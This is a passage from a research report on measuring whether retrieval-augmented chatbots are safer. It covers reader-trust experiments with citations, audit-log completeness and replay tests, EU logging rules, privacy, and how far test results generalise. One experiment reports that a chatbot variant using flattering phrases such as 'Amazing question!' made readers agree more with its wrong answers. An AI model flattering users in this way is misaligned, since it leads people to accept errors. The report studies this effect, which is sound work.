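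Many auditors also have a stake in the outcome. NewsGuard sells data that AI companies can use as safeguards, so it may gain business from reports that chatbots need them. Public broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences and were grading answers about their own field, though they also know that field better than most other graders would. Developers have the opposite incentive, to publish tests that their products pass.

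A conflict of interest is a reason to ask for the questions, answers and grades, so that someone without that interest can regrade a sample, but it isn't evidence that a result is wrong. Agnoli and colleagues published their full dataset. NewsGuard says it gives researchers prompts and examples on request, which allows some checking but less than open publication would.

### Single incidents

Public debate about these products often focuses on one striking mistake, such as one that NPR documented. A video made to look like the work of the French magazine *Le Point* claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media spread it. When asked about the claim, Meta AI attributed it to a report by *Le Point*, which had never published such a story. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph of its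 answer that it had found no official confirmation.

This case shows that a product with web access can pass on a forgery under the name of a reputable source. A reader who judges claims by the publication behind them would be more likely to believe it. The case doesn't establish how the mistake arose. Meta AI may have read a page that repeated the false attribution, or misread one that reported on the forgery. An investigator would need the search results the model received to find out.

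The case also doesn't establish an error rate, because nobody counted the similar questions that Meta AI answered correctly. The number of such reports grows with use. If a product answered a billion questions a day and made an absurd mistake on one in a million, people could post 1,000 new examples a day. A rarely used product could have a much higher error rate without any of its mistakes being reported in the news.

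A successful demonstration has the same limitation. All six chatbots and Google's summary recognised the false premise when NPR and NewsGuard asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. Across all 30 questions, however, the chatbots gave a clear debunking only about three-quarters of the time, so the monastery question alone would make them look more reliable than they were.

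However, one incident is enough to disprove a claim that something never happens. *Hallucination-Free?* mentions a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025. If the product linked even one of those citations, the promise about linked citations was false.

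## Experiments with readers

An audit counts wrong answers, but a wrong answer usually does harm only if a reader believes and acts on it. A system that makes fewer mistakes could still do more harm if readers find its mistakes more convincing. Testing for this requires experiments that measure what people do with an answer as well as whether it is right.

### Errors that readers accept

If $e$ is the share of answers that are wrong and $a$ is the share of those that readers accept, then accepted errors make up $e \times a$ of all answers. This product replaces the plain error rate in the expected-harm sum. In the following invented example, retrieval cuts errors from 20% to 12%, but citations make the remaining errors more convincing.

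| | Ungrounded | Retrieval-augmented |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20% | 12% |
| Share of wrong answers that readers accept | 40% | 70% |
| Accepted errors, as a share of all answers | 8% | 8.4% |

Retrieval has removed two fifths of the errors, yet readers accept slightly more errors than before. Retrieval would reduce accepted errors only if readers accepted fewer than $8/12$, or about 67%, of the errors that remain.

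Acceptance can rise this much only if readers started out sceptical. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* mentions a finding by Wharton researchers that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. From there, acceptance could rise only to 100%, so the same fall in errors would cut accepted errors from 16% of answers to at most 12%. The risk is therefore greatest for readers who would have doubted an ungrounded answer.

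Readers also lose out when they reject right answers. If they accept a share $b$ of the right answers to yes/no questions, the share of their decisions that are right is

$$(1 - e)\,b + e\,(1 - a)$$

Suppose readers in the example accept 80% of right answers instead of 60%. Their share of right decisions then rises from 60% to 74%, even though they also accept more wrong answers. With more than two options, rejecting a wrong answer helps less, because the reader may choose another wrong one.

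### Citations and stated trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person was randomly assigned to see zero, one or five citations. The citations were numbers that showed a web address when hovered over. Some participants saw addresses from a Google search for the text of the answer, while others saw addresses picked at random from the results for earlier participants' questions.

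Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one citation and five citations could be due to chance.

Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is weak. After adjusting for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by only 0.13 (the published coefficients are 0.394 for having citations and −0.268, added to that, if they were random). The spread of the ratings implies a standard error of about 0.1, so the 0.13 could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the analysis treated each person's ten ratings as independent.

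Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, and they trusted those answers less. But checking was not assigned, so they may have checked because they already distrusted the answer, as Ding and colleagues suggest, or lost trust after seeing the address. The number of citations was assigned at random, so its effect on checking is easier to interpret. Of the people shown five citations, 58% checked at least one, compared with 25% of those shown one. Some of this difference may come from accidental checks, since a mouse is more likely to pass over one of five numbers.

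The website added the citations after ChatGPT had written its answer, so the experiment isolates the effect of displaying citations from any effect of retrieval on the answer. It didn't vary whether the answers were correct, so it can't show whether the extra trust was misplaced.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, used a much larger sample of 4,927 US adults. They took Google's AI-written answers to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, and randomly varied how they presented the same text. Adding links raised trust by 0.09 points on a 7-point scale, which is a tiny effect, though the sample was large enough to detect it.

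Li and Aral also replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by only 0.02, which could be chance. This suggests that readers rarely notice one bad link, even though participants who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each page. It doesn't show that readers would trust a list of entirely invented references as much as a real one.

### Trust ratings and decisions

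A trust rating doesn't show what a reader will do. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured decisions as well as ratings in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 US adults eight yes/no questions, each with a response from a fictional AI system called Theta. Participants didn't know that Theta was wrong half the time. Responses were randomly assigned to include an explanation, three links, both or neither. The questions were hard enough that most people in a pilot study had answered them wrongly.

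| Theta's response | Readers who accepted a right answer | Readers who accepted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points when the answer came without an explanation, and by 5.9 points (95% confidence interval roughly 0 to 12) when it came with one, as most chatbot answers do. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

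Links without an explanation protected readers best against wrong answers. But by the formula above, links with an explanation lead to more right decisions unless the system is wrong more than about 43% of the time.

When a wrong answer had no explanation, adding links raised readers' average rating of its justification from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, even though fewer readers accepted the answer. A rise in trust, as in the previous two experiments, therefore doesn't show that readers will make more mistakes.

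In Li and Aral's experiment, marking uncertain statements in colour lowered trust by 0.16 points, a larger change than links produced. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found that colour-coded highlighting helped people detect errors and make more accurate decisions. A designer who aimed only to raise trust might therefore reject highlighting, even though it makes readers safer.

In experiments by Spatharioti and colleagues, people relied too much on wrong answers from a search tool built on a language model when the tool had no highlighting. When the model was right, their decisions were about as accurate as those of people using traditional search. The comparison didn't include an ungrounded model.

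### When the source repeats the mistake

The links in Theta's responses led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, so a reader who opened one below a wrong answer could often find the right answer there. The same is true when a retrieval system misreads a good passage. But if the passage itself is wrong, as in the altered text about "Anne Archer", opening the link will confirm the wrong answer. The experiment may therefore overstate how much links protect readers from errors in a real corpus.

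Contradictions within an answer can also help readers notice errors. One of Theta's wrong responses stated that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. Readers accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap. If retrieval made wrong answers more coherent, readers would have fewer contradictions to alert them to errors.

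### Who checks, and which answers

Most readers of Theta's responses never opened a link (189 of 308). When the answer was wrong, readers who opened a link decided correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Careful people may be more likely to click, so this difference doesn't measure the effect of clicking. But checking often fails, since readers who opened at least one link still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time.

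Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had asked participants not to do their own searches, but Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, let 199 people use any source they liked while answering six difficult multiple-choice questions. A chatbot with web search gave each person three right and three wrong answers, all with working links. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

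Wrong answers from the chatbot had no detectable effect on whether people looked at other websites. Personal habits mattered far more. There were 82 participants who visited a non-AI website for all six questions and 63 who never visited one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit one. Readers therefore can't be relied on to check a chatbot's answer when it is wrong.

Only about 1% of visits to websites other than AI tools came through the chatbot's own links. A search button beside the chatbot encouraged people to look elsewhere, so this share could be higher in an ordinary product. Still, counting only clicks on citations would have missed nearly all the checking.

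Visiting more websites was not associated with more accurate decisions. People who consulted other AI tools more were more accurate overall, but they did no better on the questions where they consulted them more than usual, so people who seek second opinions may already be more accurate. Receiving a right answer from the chatbot multiplied the odds of a right decision by about eight ($e^{2.06}$). Being free to check didn't make up for a wrong answer, which is a good reason to keep measuring error rates.

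Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned half the participants a version of the chatbot that used emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!". These participants agreed with its wrong answers more often, though their accuracy on those questions didn't fall significantly. These results may not hold for the general public, because most people who started the survey left after learning that they had to install the extension.

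### Experts and lay readers

All of these studies recruited from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, except the experiments by Spatharioti and colleagues, whose participants may have been similar. The studies therefore offer little evidence about a doctor who asks about a drug or a lawyer who asks about a case. An expert may recognise a false claim without opening a source. But expertise doesn't necessarily remove the problem, because if an expert accepts 30% of wrong ungrounded answers and a lay reader accepts 80%, the expert's acceptance rate has much more room to rise.

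Feeling knowledgeable is different from being an expert. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who said they were familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers and less likely to decide correctly. A study of expertise therefore has to test what participants know or recruit people with relevant qualifications.

### A trial that would answer the question

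None of these experiments randomly assigned readers to retrieval-augmented or ungrounded answers and then measured whether they decided correctly. The experiment with Theta comes closest, but it added links to answers without changing their text. Retrieval can also change the text, which can change the kinds of error readers have to catch.

A trial could combine the two changes as follows:

1. The same model answers a set of questions with and without retrieval, and independent experts identify the errors in both sets of answers.
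2. The experimenters randomly assign each reader one version of each answer, with citations either shown or hidden. For ungrounded answers, software finds the citations afterwards.
3. Readers make a decision, such as choosing a dose or deciding whether to see a doctor, and can check other sources as they normally would.
4. The experimenters score each decision against a fixed key and weight mistakes by severity.

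Comparing retrieval-augmented and ungrounded answers with citations hidden would show the effect of retrieval on the text, and comparing shown with hidden citations would show the effect of displaying sources. A group using its usual sources would show whether either system was worth adopting. The answers should have the same tone and similar length. Experts in an earlier study recognised retrieval-augmented answers even without citations, so hiding citations wouldn't fully conceal retrieval from them. The experiment should therefore measure readers' decisions rather than their opinions of the answers.

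Experiments should use errors the systems actually made, because errors written by experimenters might not reflect the difference between a misread passage and a false one. Experiments also need enough wrong answers to measure accurately how often readers accept them. In the invented example, 8% of all answers in one group and 8.4% in the other are wrong and accepted. Detecting that difference would take about 74,000 answers per group (at the 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting it). Detecting the difference between accepting 40% and 70% of wrong answers would take only about 40 wrong answers per group.

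Researchers can spend much less on an experiment by showing readers extra wrong answers, measuring how often they accept them, and multiplying that rate by an error rate from a separate test. However, readers who notice many errors may become more suspicious than they would be in everyday use. Researchers could test for this by showing a smaller group errors at their natural rate.

Researchers can also run experiments in people's everyday searches. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes a field experiment on how AI Overviews affect users' behaviour and visits to publishers. To study safety this way, researchers would also need to find out whether readers of an answer went on to make the right decision.

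## Records that let an answer be checked later

Many readers never check an answer, so an error may be noticed only after someone has acted on it. By then the web page the model read may have changed, and the developer may have replaced the model. To find out why Meta AI attributed a forged story to *Le Point*, for example, an investigator would need the pages it read at the time. In *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is*, tairc argues that the strongest case for retrieval is that people can trace an answer back to its evidence, but that they can do this only if the system preserves enough information to reconstruct what happened.

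### What to record

Audit completeness is the share of answers whose stored record is enough to reconstruct how the system produced them. It isn't an established measure. This definition and the twelve fields below draw on logging practice, mainly tairc's list and the advice in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

| Field | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|
| Original query | What the user asked |
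| Rewritten query | Whether rewording changed the question |
| Corpus version | Which documents the system could have found |
| Search settings | How the system filtered and ranked passages |
| Passages returned, with ranks | What the search found |
| Exact text given to the model | Which instructions and passages the model received |
| Model version | Which model wrote the answer |
| Model settings | How much randomness the operator allowed |
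| Answer | What the user read |
| Link from each claim to its passage | Which evidence the system offered for the claim |
| Time | Which rules and facts were current |
| Human corrections | Who changed the answer, when and why |

The search settings should include the version of the model that turns text into vectors. If an operator replaces that model, similarity scores from before and after the change can't be compared.

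The exact text given to the model needs its own field in the log because the model may receive only part of what the search found. *APTInvestBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that investigate cyberattacks, logs the identifiers of the records that each system retrieved. Some of these records came with only a shortened preview, so the identifiers alone don't show that the model received the full content.

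### Two ways to count

Suppose there are $N$ answers and $K$ fields, and let $x_{ik}$ be 1 if the record of answer $i$ contains field $k$ and 0 otherwise. The share of fields present, $F$, and the share of answers with every field present, $C$, are

$$F = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} x_{ik}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{k=1}^{K} x_{ik}$$

The share of fields present, $F$, can differ widely from the share of records with every field present, $C$. If each of 12 fields is present 98% of the time, independently of the others, $F$ is 98% but $C$ is only $0.98^{12}$, or about 78%. Without independence, $C$ could be anywhere from 76% to 98%, depending on how the missing fields cluster, as with errors in claims. With independence, each field would have to be present 99.92% of the time for 99% of records to be complete.

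Other fields have measures similar to both. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, propose measuring the share of an AI agent's relevant actions that appear in its log, and the share of required fields that an auditor can recover for each logged action. *Auditable Climate Risk Intelligence from Fragmented ESG Data* (2026) counts only complete records, as $C$ does. It reports that 94.7% of the anomalies its software flagged in synthetic company emissions data had a complete chain from source to follow-up.

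$F$ can be high even when a log has a serious gap, because some questions depend on a single field. Suppose a hospital requires every answer about doses to come from the current edition of a guideline. If its system never stores the corpus version, an auditor can't check whether any answer followed this rule, even though 11 of the 12 fields are always present. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a log omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from the log whether the system followed the rule, however many events the log contains.

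A blank field is also ambiguous. If the rewritten query is missing, the system may have searched with the user's own words, or it may have reworded the question and not stored the result. The system should write "none" when a step didn't occur.

A record can have every field filled in and still contain errors. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026) checked 200 records describing academic papers and found all 25 expected fields in each. Two AI models then compared a smaller sample of the records with the papers. One found unsupported content in 7 of 100 sections of the records, and the other found it in 3. Retrieval logs are a different kind of record, but they could have the same problem, especially if a language model fills in the links between claims and passages.

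### How complete existing records are

Ordinary retrieval software doesn't necessarily keep all of these records. *ContextNest* (2026) points out that the standard design has no built-in way to record which version of a document informed an answer, so an operator has to add one. Some toolkits keep logs for other purposes. *ragR* (2026), a retrieval toolkit for the programming language R, can log each interaction so that software can score the answers later. A log designed for scoring may omit details an investigator needs, such as the state of the corpus on a particular day.

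No one seems to have published figures for audit completeness in retrieval products, but similar measurements for AI agents suggest that large gaps are common. In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, Solozobov (2026) scored four sets of agent records on twelve fields of his own. The scores ranged from 0.458 to 0.833, equivalent to 5.5 to 10 complete fields. None of the records met the conditions for rerunning a decision under changed circumstances. In an artificial example, his release-readiness check accepted a score of 0.667, so it would pass records that are incomplete under $C$.

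His earlier pilot, *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), compared six trace formats from different vendors. An investigator could recover the policy behind a decision from three of the formats but not from the other three. Both papers use small samples, so they are better evidence that gaps exist than of how common the gaps are.

A more practical test, recommended by *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026), is whether software can use the stored records to answer common audit questions, such as which claims in a final report lack support. A system could log every prompt and still fail this test if nothing connects the prompts to the claims. The operator of a retrieval system might ask which of last month's answers used a particular page.

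### Answers that never reached the log

An operator who calculates completeness from the log alone will miss answers that were never recorded. Suppose a log contains 9,000 records, each with all twelve fields, but the web server sent 10,000 answers. Completeness would be 100% based on the log, but the true figure is 90%. The number of answers therefore has to come from a separate system that every answer must pass through, such as the web server.

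*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered its entries, from its completeness. A digital signature can reveal that someone changed an entry, but not that the system failed to write one.

Protecting records against changes is still worthwhile, and it may add little delay. Nian and colleagues describe a tool that checks an agent's actions before they happen and writes signed records, each linked to the previous one. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. They developed the tool themselves, so an independent measurement would be more convincing.

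Missing records affect some conclusions more than others. Suppose an operator claims that every answer in March used the current guideline. Under Zhao's rules, one authentic record of an answer that used an old edition contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that the log covers every answer and that each one complied. If the auditor has neither a contradicting record nor that evidence, the claim remains undecidable.

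### A replay test

Counting fields shows whether a record has something in each place, but not whether an investigator can use it. A replay test checks this directly:

1. List all the answers from a given period, using a source other than the log, and draw a random sample. Keep the identifiers of the sampled answers. *Deep Academic Survey* warns that the random seed alone can't recreate a sample once the collection has changed.
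2. Give the stored records to someone outside the team, who gets no other help.
3. Have this person rebuild the exact text that the model received, rerun the search on the stored version of the corpus and follow each claim to its passage.
4. Count the answers they can't reconstruct, and note the cause of each failure.

The following results are invented, for a sample of 200 answers:

| Cause of failure | What the outsider finds | Answers |
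|---|---|---|
| Changed page | The link works, but the page no longer contains the passage | 11 |
| Dead link | The page is gone | 5 |
| Missing version | The record doesn't identify the corpus or model version | 6 |
| Undisclosed search step | The stored query and settings return different passages | 2 |

The outsider reconstructed 176 of the 200 answers, so audit completeness is 88%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 83% to 92%. Counting the records with every field filled might have given 97%, because only the six records without a version had an empty field. Storing the text of each passage instead of a link would have prevented 16 of the 24 failures.

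Rerunning the model is less informative than rerunning the search. A model with a random element can give different answers to identical input, so a different answer doesn't mean the record is incomplete. The record therefore has to contain the original answer.

*Correct Now, Insufficient Later* (2026), a study of how models compress long inputs, reports similar checks on its own experiments. A replay of the steps without randomness matched all 4,608 stored results exactly, though the paper notes that this doesn't verify the requests the models wrote themselves. A recount from the stored evidence found 10,361 completed operations, one fewer than previously claimed.

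*RAG-Stress* (2026) kept the messages, raw answers and model fingerprints from a retrieval experiment, so others can recalculate its scores without running a model. In *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026), a review of an AI pipeline called Praxa lacked the exact code and raw inputs for one comparison, so the reviewers could repeat the arithmetic behind its confidence intervals but couldn't rerun the comparison.

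### Open pipelines and closed products

Vollmer and colleagues released their own pipeline with a log of every passage it retrieved, so anyone can rerun its searches. They also tested a Custom GPT, a chatbot they set up on OpenAI's website with the same guideline. Its search step is proprietary, and they had to copy its answers by hand. An outsider who finds a mistake in one of those answers can't tell whether the search missed the right passage or the model misread it.

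The closed product was not significantly more accurate than GPT-5 with the open pipeline. The automated judge rated them 4.58 and 4.48 out of 5. Even with the open pipeline, not every answer is repeatable, because some of the models run on a provider's servers and the provider can change them.

OpenAI may have detailed internal logs of the Custom GPT's searches. If so, audit completeness could be high for the company but zero for everyone else, so anyone publishing a figure for it should say who had access to the records.

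### From a record to a correction

An answer can be false even when its record is complete. If someone alters a passage so that the system answers "Anne Archer" instead of "Tami Lynn", the log can accurately record the query, the altered passage and the wrong answer. The record reduces harm only if someone examines it and corrects the error.

Retrieval makes errors easier to trace. Once an investigator has found an altered passage, they can search the log for every other answer that used it, fix the corpus and warn the people affected. An ungrounded system can log its prompts and model version, but it has no retrieved passages to inspect. If the model learned a falsehood in training, the operator can't look up which other answers depended on it and has to test the model on related questions instead.

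Audit completeness doesn't capture this advantage. Only seven of the twelve fields apply to an ungrounded answer, because there is no search to record. If each field is present 98% of the time, about 87% of the ungrounded system's records will be complete, compared with 78% of the retrieval system's. The ungrounded system scores higher because it has fewer fields to record, so the difference isn't evidence that it is safer.

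The speed of correction matters too. Suppose an outdated passage causes 40 wrong answers a day and takes 2 days to fix once found. If the operator finds it after 30 days, users will receive 1,280 wrong answers. If a weekly review finds it after 7 days, they will receive 360.

An operator who claims that logging makes a system safer should report how many answers people checked, how many errors they found, and how long it took to find and fix them. The number of errors means little by itself, since 50 errors could come from checking 500 answers or 50,000. If reviewers check a random 5% of answers and correct only the errors in that sample, about 95% of the errors will remain. They can remove many more by tracing each error to its cause and fixing the cause.

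### Research on provenance

Much of the research on provenance, or where something came from, doesn't address what an investigator would ask about a particular answer. The survey by Ni and colleagues treats accountability in retrieval systems mainly as a matter of ownership and concentrates on watermarks, hidden patterns that can link a text to the model or dataset behind it. A watermark might establish which company's model wrote a wrong dose, but it wouldn't identify the passage the dose came from.

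*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes logging the history of a deployed system, including its training, evaluation and configuration changes. In one example, an assistant writes clinical notes, some of which lack follow-up instructions. The trail could show when someone changed the template and whether a safeguard for mandatory sections was on, but it wouldn't replace a review of the patients' charts. Someone investigating a retrieval system needs this history as well as the record of each answer, because a change in settings may explain why many answers went wrong at once.

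Other methods test which documents influenced an answer. Ni and colleagues describe RAGE, a tool that changes the combination of sources given to a model and shows how the answer changes. This addresses citations that a model attaches after answering from memory. An investigator can apply RAGE to a past answer only if the record contains the exact text and the same version of the model is still available.

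When logs are missing, researchers can sometimes recover part of the history from the finished text. Nian and colleagues describe a method that uses hidden signals in the text to identify which of several cooperating AI agents wrote each part. It attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly in the main tests, but only 22% to 24% after all agent identifiers were removed. It also can't recover a retrieved passage that wasn't stored.

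### Logging duties in the European Union

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, and developers must build in this ability. Articles 19 and 26 require both developers and the organisations that use the systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026), an anonymous blog post. The Act can apply to companies outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) shows.

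The duties haven't started yet because an amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products under EU safety law. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists recruitment, credit checks, education, law enforcement and border control among the uses with the earlier date. Retrieval alone doesn't make a system high-risk, so Article 12 normally wouldn't apply to an assistant that answers questions about soul music.

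The law also doesn't define a sufficient record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that the logging duties presuppose a record of the prompt, retrieved context, template and model configuration. Zhao notes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, and that standards bodies are still drafting guidance. An operator could therefore meet the legal requirement and still be unable to reconstruct some answers.

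Six months may also be too short if harm takes longer to appear. An operator can't create a missing record afterwards, so Ben, who writes for the software vendor Grepture, recommends starting to collect logs well before the deadline.

### The privacy cost

Records that help an investigator can also expose users. A person may ask a chatbot about an illness, a debt or a crime, and a log that stores the question with the time and an account name could seriously harm them if it leaked. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that monitoring individual queries raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring how developers train models.

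Either kind of system can log private questions, but a retrieval system's logs also contain the retrieved passages, which may include information about other people. If an assistant searches personnel files, each log entry could copy part of an employee's file to a place with weaker access controls. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, India's data protection law limits the use of retrieved personal data to the purpose the person agreed to. Courts can also order companies to hand over stored records.

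Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs can conflict with the data minimisation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which calls for collecting no more personal data than necessary. They suggest encryption, redaction, selective recording and access limits, but say they haven't established which of these methods preserve enough detail for an audit.

Redaction can remove the detail that explains an error. If someone mentions that they weigh 45 kg and the system tells them they can take 4 g of paracetamol a day, the answer is dangerous because of their weight, which a log that deletes health information would hide. Replacing the question with a hash, a fingerprint calculated from the text, would let an investigator confirm that a copy of the question is genuine, but not recover the question without a copy.

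An operator can reduce the privacy risk by storing account names separately from the questions and deleting full records after a fixed period. Deletion will lower audit completeness for older answers, so the operator should report records it deleted on purpose separately from those it failed to create. Otherwise, it could improve its score by keeping private questions longer than necessary.

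## How far a test result can be extended

Nobody can test a system on every question it will receive, so any claim that it is safer goes somewhat beyond the evidence. In its Generative AI Profile (2024), NIST advises organisations not to extrapolate performance from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments". One of its examples is the professional licensing exam, since a model that passes one won't necessarily be reliable in that profession. NIST also asks organisations to test under conditions similar to real use and to document how far the results apply.

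Later guidance is more about how to run a test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) introduces a draft that covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on this draft but does not cover how to interpret results. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's goals.

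### What a clean record can rule out

If a system's true failure rate is $p$, the probability of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
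| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

When Vollmer and colleagues gave DeepSeek the right section of the guideline directly, they found no hallucinations in 50 answers. The true rate could still be nearly 6%, which would mean 58 answers with hallucinations a day in a system that answers 1,000 questions daily.

The formula assumes independent trials, and repeated answers to one question aren't independent. In their original round, Vollmer and colleagues put 50 questions to each model three times, which gave 150 answers per model. Differences between questions accounted for 71% of the variation in accuracy, so the three answers to a question tended to be good or bad together. With $n$ questions, $m$ answers to each and a correlation of $\rho$ between answers to the same question, the equivalent number of independent answers is

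$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{150}{1 + 2 \times 0.71} \approx 62$$

Even 62 may be slightly too high, because the 0.71 describes answers to the same question from any of the models, and repeated answers from one model may be more alike than that. If the repeated answers were always equally good, 150 answers would be worth only 50 independent ones. Vollmer and colleagues had calculated that they needed at least 108 independent answers per model, and they counted all 150 towards this target. A later analysis that allowed for the repetition still found clear differences between the models. Repetition is less of a problem in an on/off comparison, which pairs the answers.

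NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. If $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between questions and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between repeated answers to one question, the variance of an estimate of generalized accuracy is

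$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}$$

Repeating the same questions reduces only the uncertainty that comes from variation in a system's answers to each question, while adding questions also reduces the uncertainty that comes from which questions were chosen. Benchmark accuracy covers only the questions in the test, so only the first kind of uncertainty affects it, and its confidence interval is narrower than the one for generalized accuracy, which extends to similar questions outside the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. An operator who wants to say that a system is safer in use needs the wider interval for generalized accuracy.

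### Weighting the results by real use

Even the wider interval applies only to questions like those in the test. Vollmer and colleagues selected 25 further questions from the guideline's recommendations. On these, retrieval raised accuracy by 1.11 points (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.30), well above the 0.64 points on the original 50, even though the guideline and the models were the same. Questions selected this way may suit retrieval especially well. A different selection could have produced a smaller gain than the original 50 did.

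An operator who knows which questions people really ask can reweight the results. If $w_t$ is the share of real use that questions of type $t$ make up, and $\Delta_t$ is the effect measured on that type, the expected effect in use is

$$\Delta_{\text{use}} = \sum_t w_t \Delta_t$$

The table applies this to expert accuracy ratings from Vollmer and colleagues' original round, using invented shares of real use. It compares their Custom GPT, which had the guideline, with DeepSeek, which didn't. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the models differ and the experts could tell which answers used the guideline, but the arithmetic would be the same if it did.

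| Difficulty | Custom GPT | DeepSeek | Gap | Share of test | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4.46 | 2.68 | 1.78 | 18% | 10% |
| Medium | 3.74 | 2.83 | 0.91 | 46% | 20% |
| Hard | 3.54 | 2.98 | 0.56 | 36% | 70% |
| Weighted gap | | | | 0.94 | 0.75 |

The Custom GPT scored higher at every difficulty level, so changing the mix of levels could not reverse the result. A new mix can reverse a result only if retrieval makes answers worse on at least one type of question, as it did for unanswerable questions in the earlier example with a break-even share of 14%.

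Reweighting also makes a result less certain if the test had few questions of a type that is common in real use. Vollmer and colleagues' 50 questions included 22 about facts, 17 about the level of a recommendation, 6 about clinical decisions and 5 describing a patient's case. Suppose the shares in a clinic are 20%, 10%, 30% and 40%. If scores vary equally within each type, the reweighted result is as precise as one from

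$$\frac{1}{\sum_t w_t^2/n_t} \approx 20$$

questions, where $n_t$ is the number of test questions of type $t$. The clinic would do better to write more patient cases than to let five of them determine 40% of the result.

Reweighting can't help with types of question that nobody tested, but an operator can calculate how much harm retrieval would have to do there to cancel its measured benefit. Suppose retrieval lowers the error rate by 10 percentage points on 80% of real questions, and nobody has tested the other 20%. Retrieval would have to raise the error rate on the untested questions by 40 percentage points to cancel the benefit ($0.8 \times 10 / 0.2$).

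Evaluators can estimate the share of each question type by sorting a random sample of logged questions. Logs from an older system give only a starting estimate, because users may ask different questions once they know the system can search.

### Other languages

*Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025) tested 18 models on medical questions in Swedish and warned clinicians against extrapolating from English tests. Model rankings carried over fairly well, since scores on its medical exam correlated at 0.87 with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. But the effect of retrieval may not carry over, because the search has to work in the new language too. If a model knows the answer in Swedish but the search returns irrelevant passages, retrieval could make its answer worse, even if it helped in English.

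Translating an English test may not be enough to show whether a result holds in another language. Moëll and colleagues considered the translated questions the least reliable part of their benchmark, partly because of translation errors and partly because models could score well by favouring "yes". OpenAI's o3 scored highest on each of the other three parts but got only 40.6% on the translated questions, compared with 56.8% for the older Llama-3.1-70B.

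### Other documents

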